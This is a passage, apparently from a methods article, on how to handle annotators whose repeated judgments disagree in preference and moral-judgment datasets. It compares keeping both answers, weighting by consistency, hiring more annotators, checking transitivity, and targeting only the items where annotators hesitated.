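A model's accuracy can be higher than people's self-agreement. If self-agreement on strong preferences is 73.9%, about 15% of answers differ from people's usual choices, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would score about 85%, as in the kidney example. The paper describes the model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching self-agreement, but there was more left to learn than that comparison may suggest.

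### Alternatives to discarding labels

The simplest alternative to filtering is to publish both answers. If an annotator chooses A and then B, a developer can train on both, which teaches the model that the choice was close. For the close calls in the worked example, 75% of the published answers would favor the usual option, compared with 90% after filtering. Later users can also apply their own filters, which they can't do if the dataset builder has deleted the inconsistent answers.

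It helps to record which answer came first. In the Estonian study by Gailit and colleagues, the two annotators' second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. The choice of texts explains part of this, but if the annotators had also come to understand the task better, it would be better to keep the second scores, and a filter that required each annotator's first and second scores to match would discard the improved ones.

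Another option is to give more weight to consistent participants, as in *RobotEQ 3.0*. Participants could select several of the five robot actions shown for each scene, so the 20 repeated scenes gave 100 yes/no decisions to compare. A participant's weight was the share of these decisions that stayed the same. The repeats added only 1.1% more judgments.

Weights of this kind have a weak effect. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, so someone who selected actions at random at that rate would repeat about half of the decisions and get a weight of about 0.5. If a model scores 60% on a participant with a weight of 0.9 and 80% on another with a weight of 0.7, the weighted average is 68.75%, compared with a simple average of 70%. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance would make the weights differ more. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, the weights affect only the combined score, not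 the participants' answers.

The team could also spend the money on new annotators, which is usually better for estimating what people in general think. Suppose that 70% of people usually choose A, the rest usually choose B, and everyone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time. Asking five people twice then estimates A's share about as precisely as asking seven people once. The five repeats add about as much precision as two new people would, but cost as much as five new people.

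Research on numerical estimates suggests the same. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* reports that averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy, but less than averaging guesses from different people. The blog post *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014) quotes a finding by Vul and Pashler that asking oneself again after three weeks helps a third as much as asking someone else. These studies used factual questions with known answers, so they are only an analogy for moral judgments.

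But new annotators can't show whether anyone would change their answer, so a good compromise is to spend most of the money on different people and a small part on repeats. A researcher who needs only population averages can then use the repeats for the statistical correction described for the Moral Machine, without deleting any data.

Instead of repeating items, the team could check whether each person's answers about different pairs are transitive. Amidei argues that this saves money and avoids the carelessness that comes with judging the same items again. The test is more useful when annotators can declare a tie, because someone comparing three items in pairs at random then passes 48% of the time (13 of 27 possible answer patterns) instead of 75%.

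A team that trusts its annotators' judgments to be transitive can collect fewer of them. If someone considers lying worse than gossiping and gossiping worse than being late, the software can infer that she considers lying worse than being late and skip that question. Comparing every pair of 100 actions takes 4,950 judgments, or about $165 per person. An efficient sorting method needs fewer than 600, or about $19.

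But every inferred answer depends on earlier answers, so one mistake can put several actions in the wrong order. Skipping the third question also makes it impossible to check whether the annotator is consistent. Amidei warns that the method doesn't suit vague criteria either. "Which is worse?" is vague in this way, because an annotator may judge one pair by the harm done and another by the intention. Her answers can then form a circle even though each one is stable.

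Finally, the team can look for signs of hesitation during the first judgment and repeat only the doubtful items. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, people who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often. The researchers interpret this switching as indecision. Slow answers could also signal hesitation, since people in the kidney studies took longer on average when they departed from their usual choices. Repeating only doubtful items would find more unstable labels for the same money, but it would make the whole dataset look less stable than it is. The team should therefore also repeat a few hundred judgments at random and use only those to estimate self-agreement.
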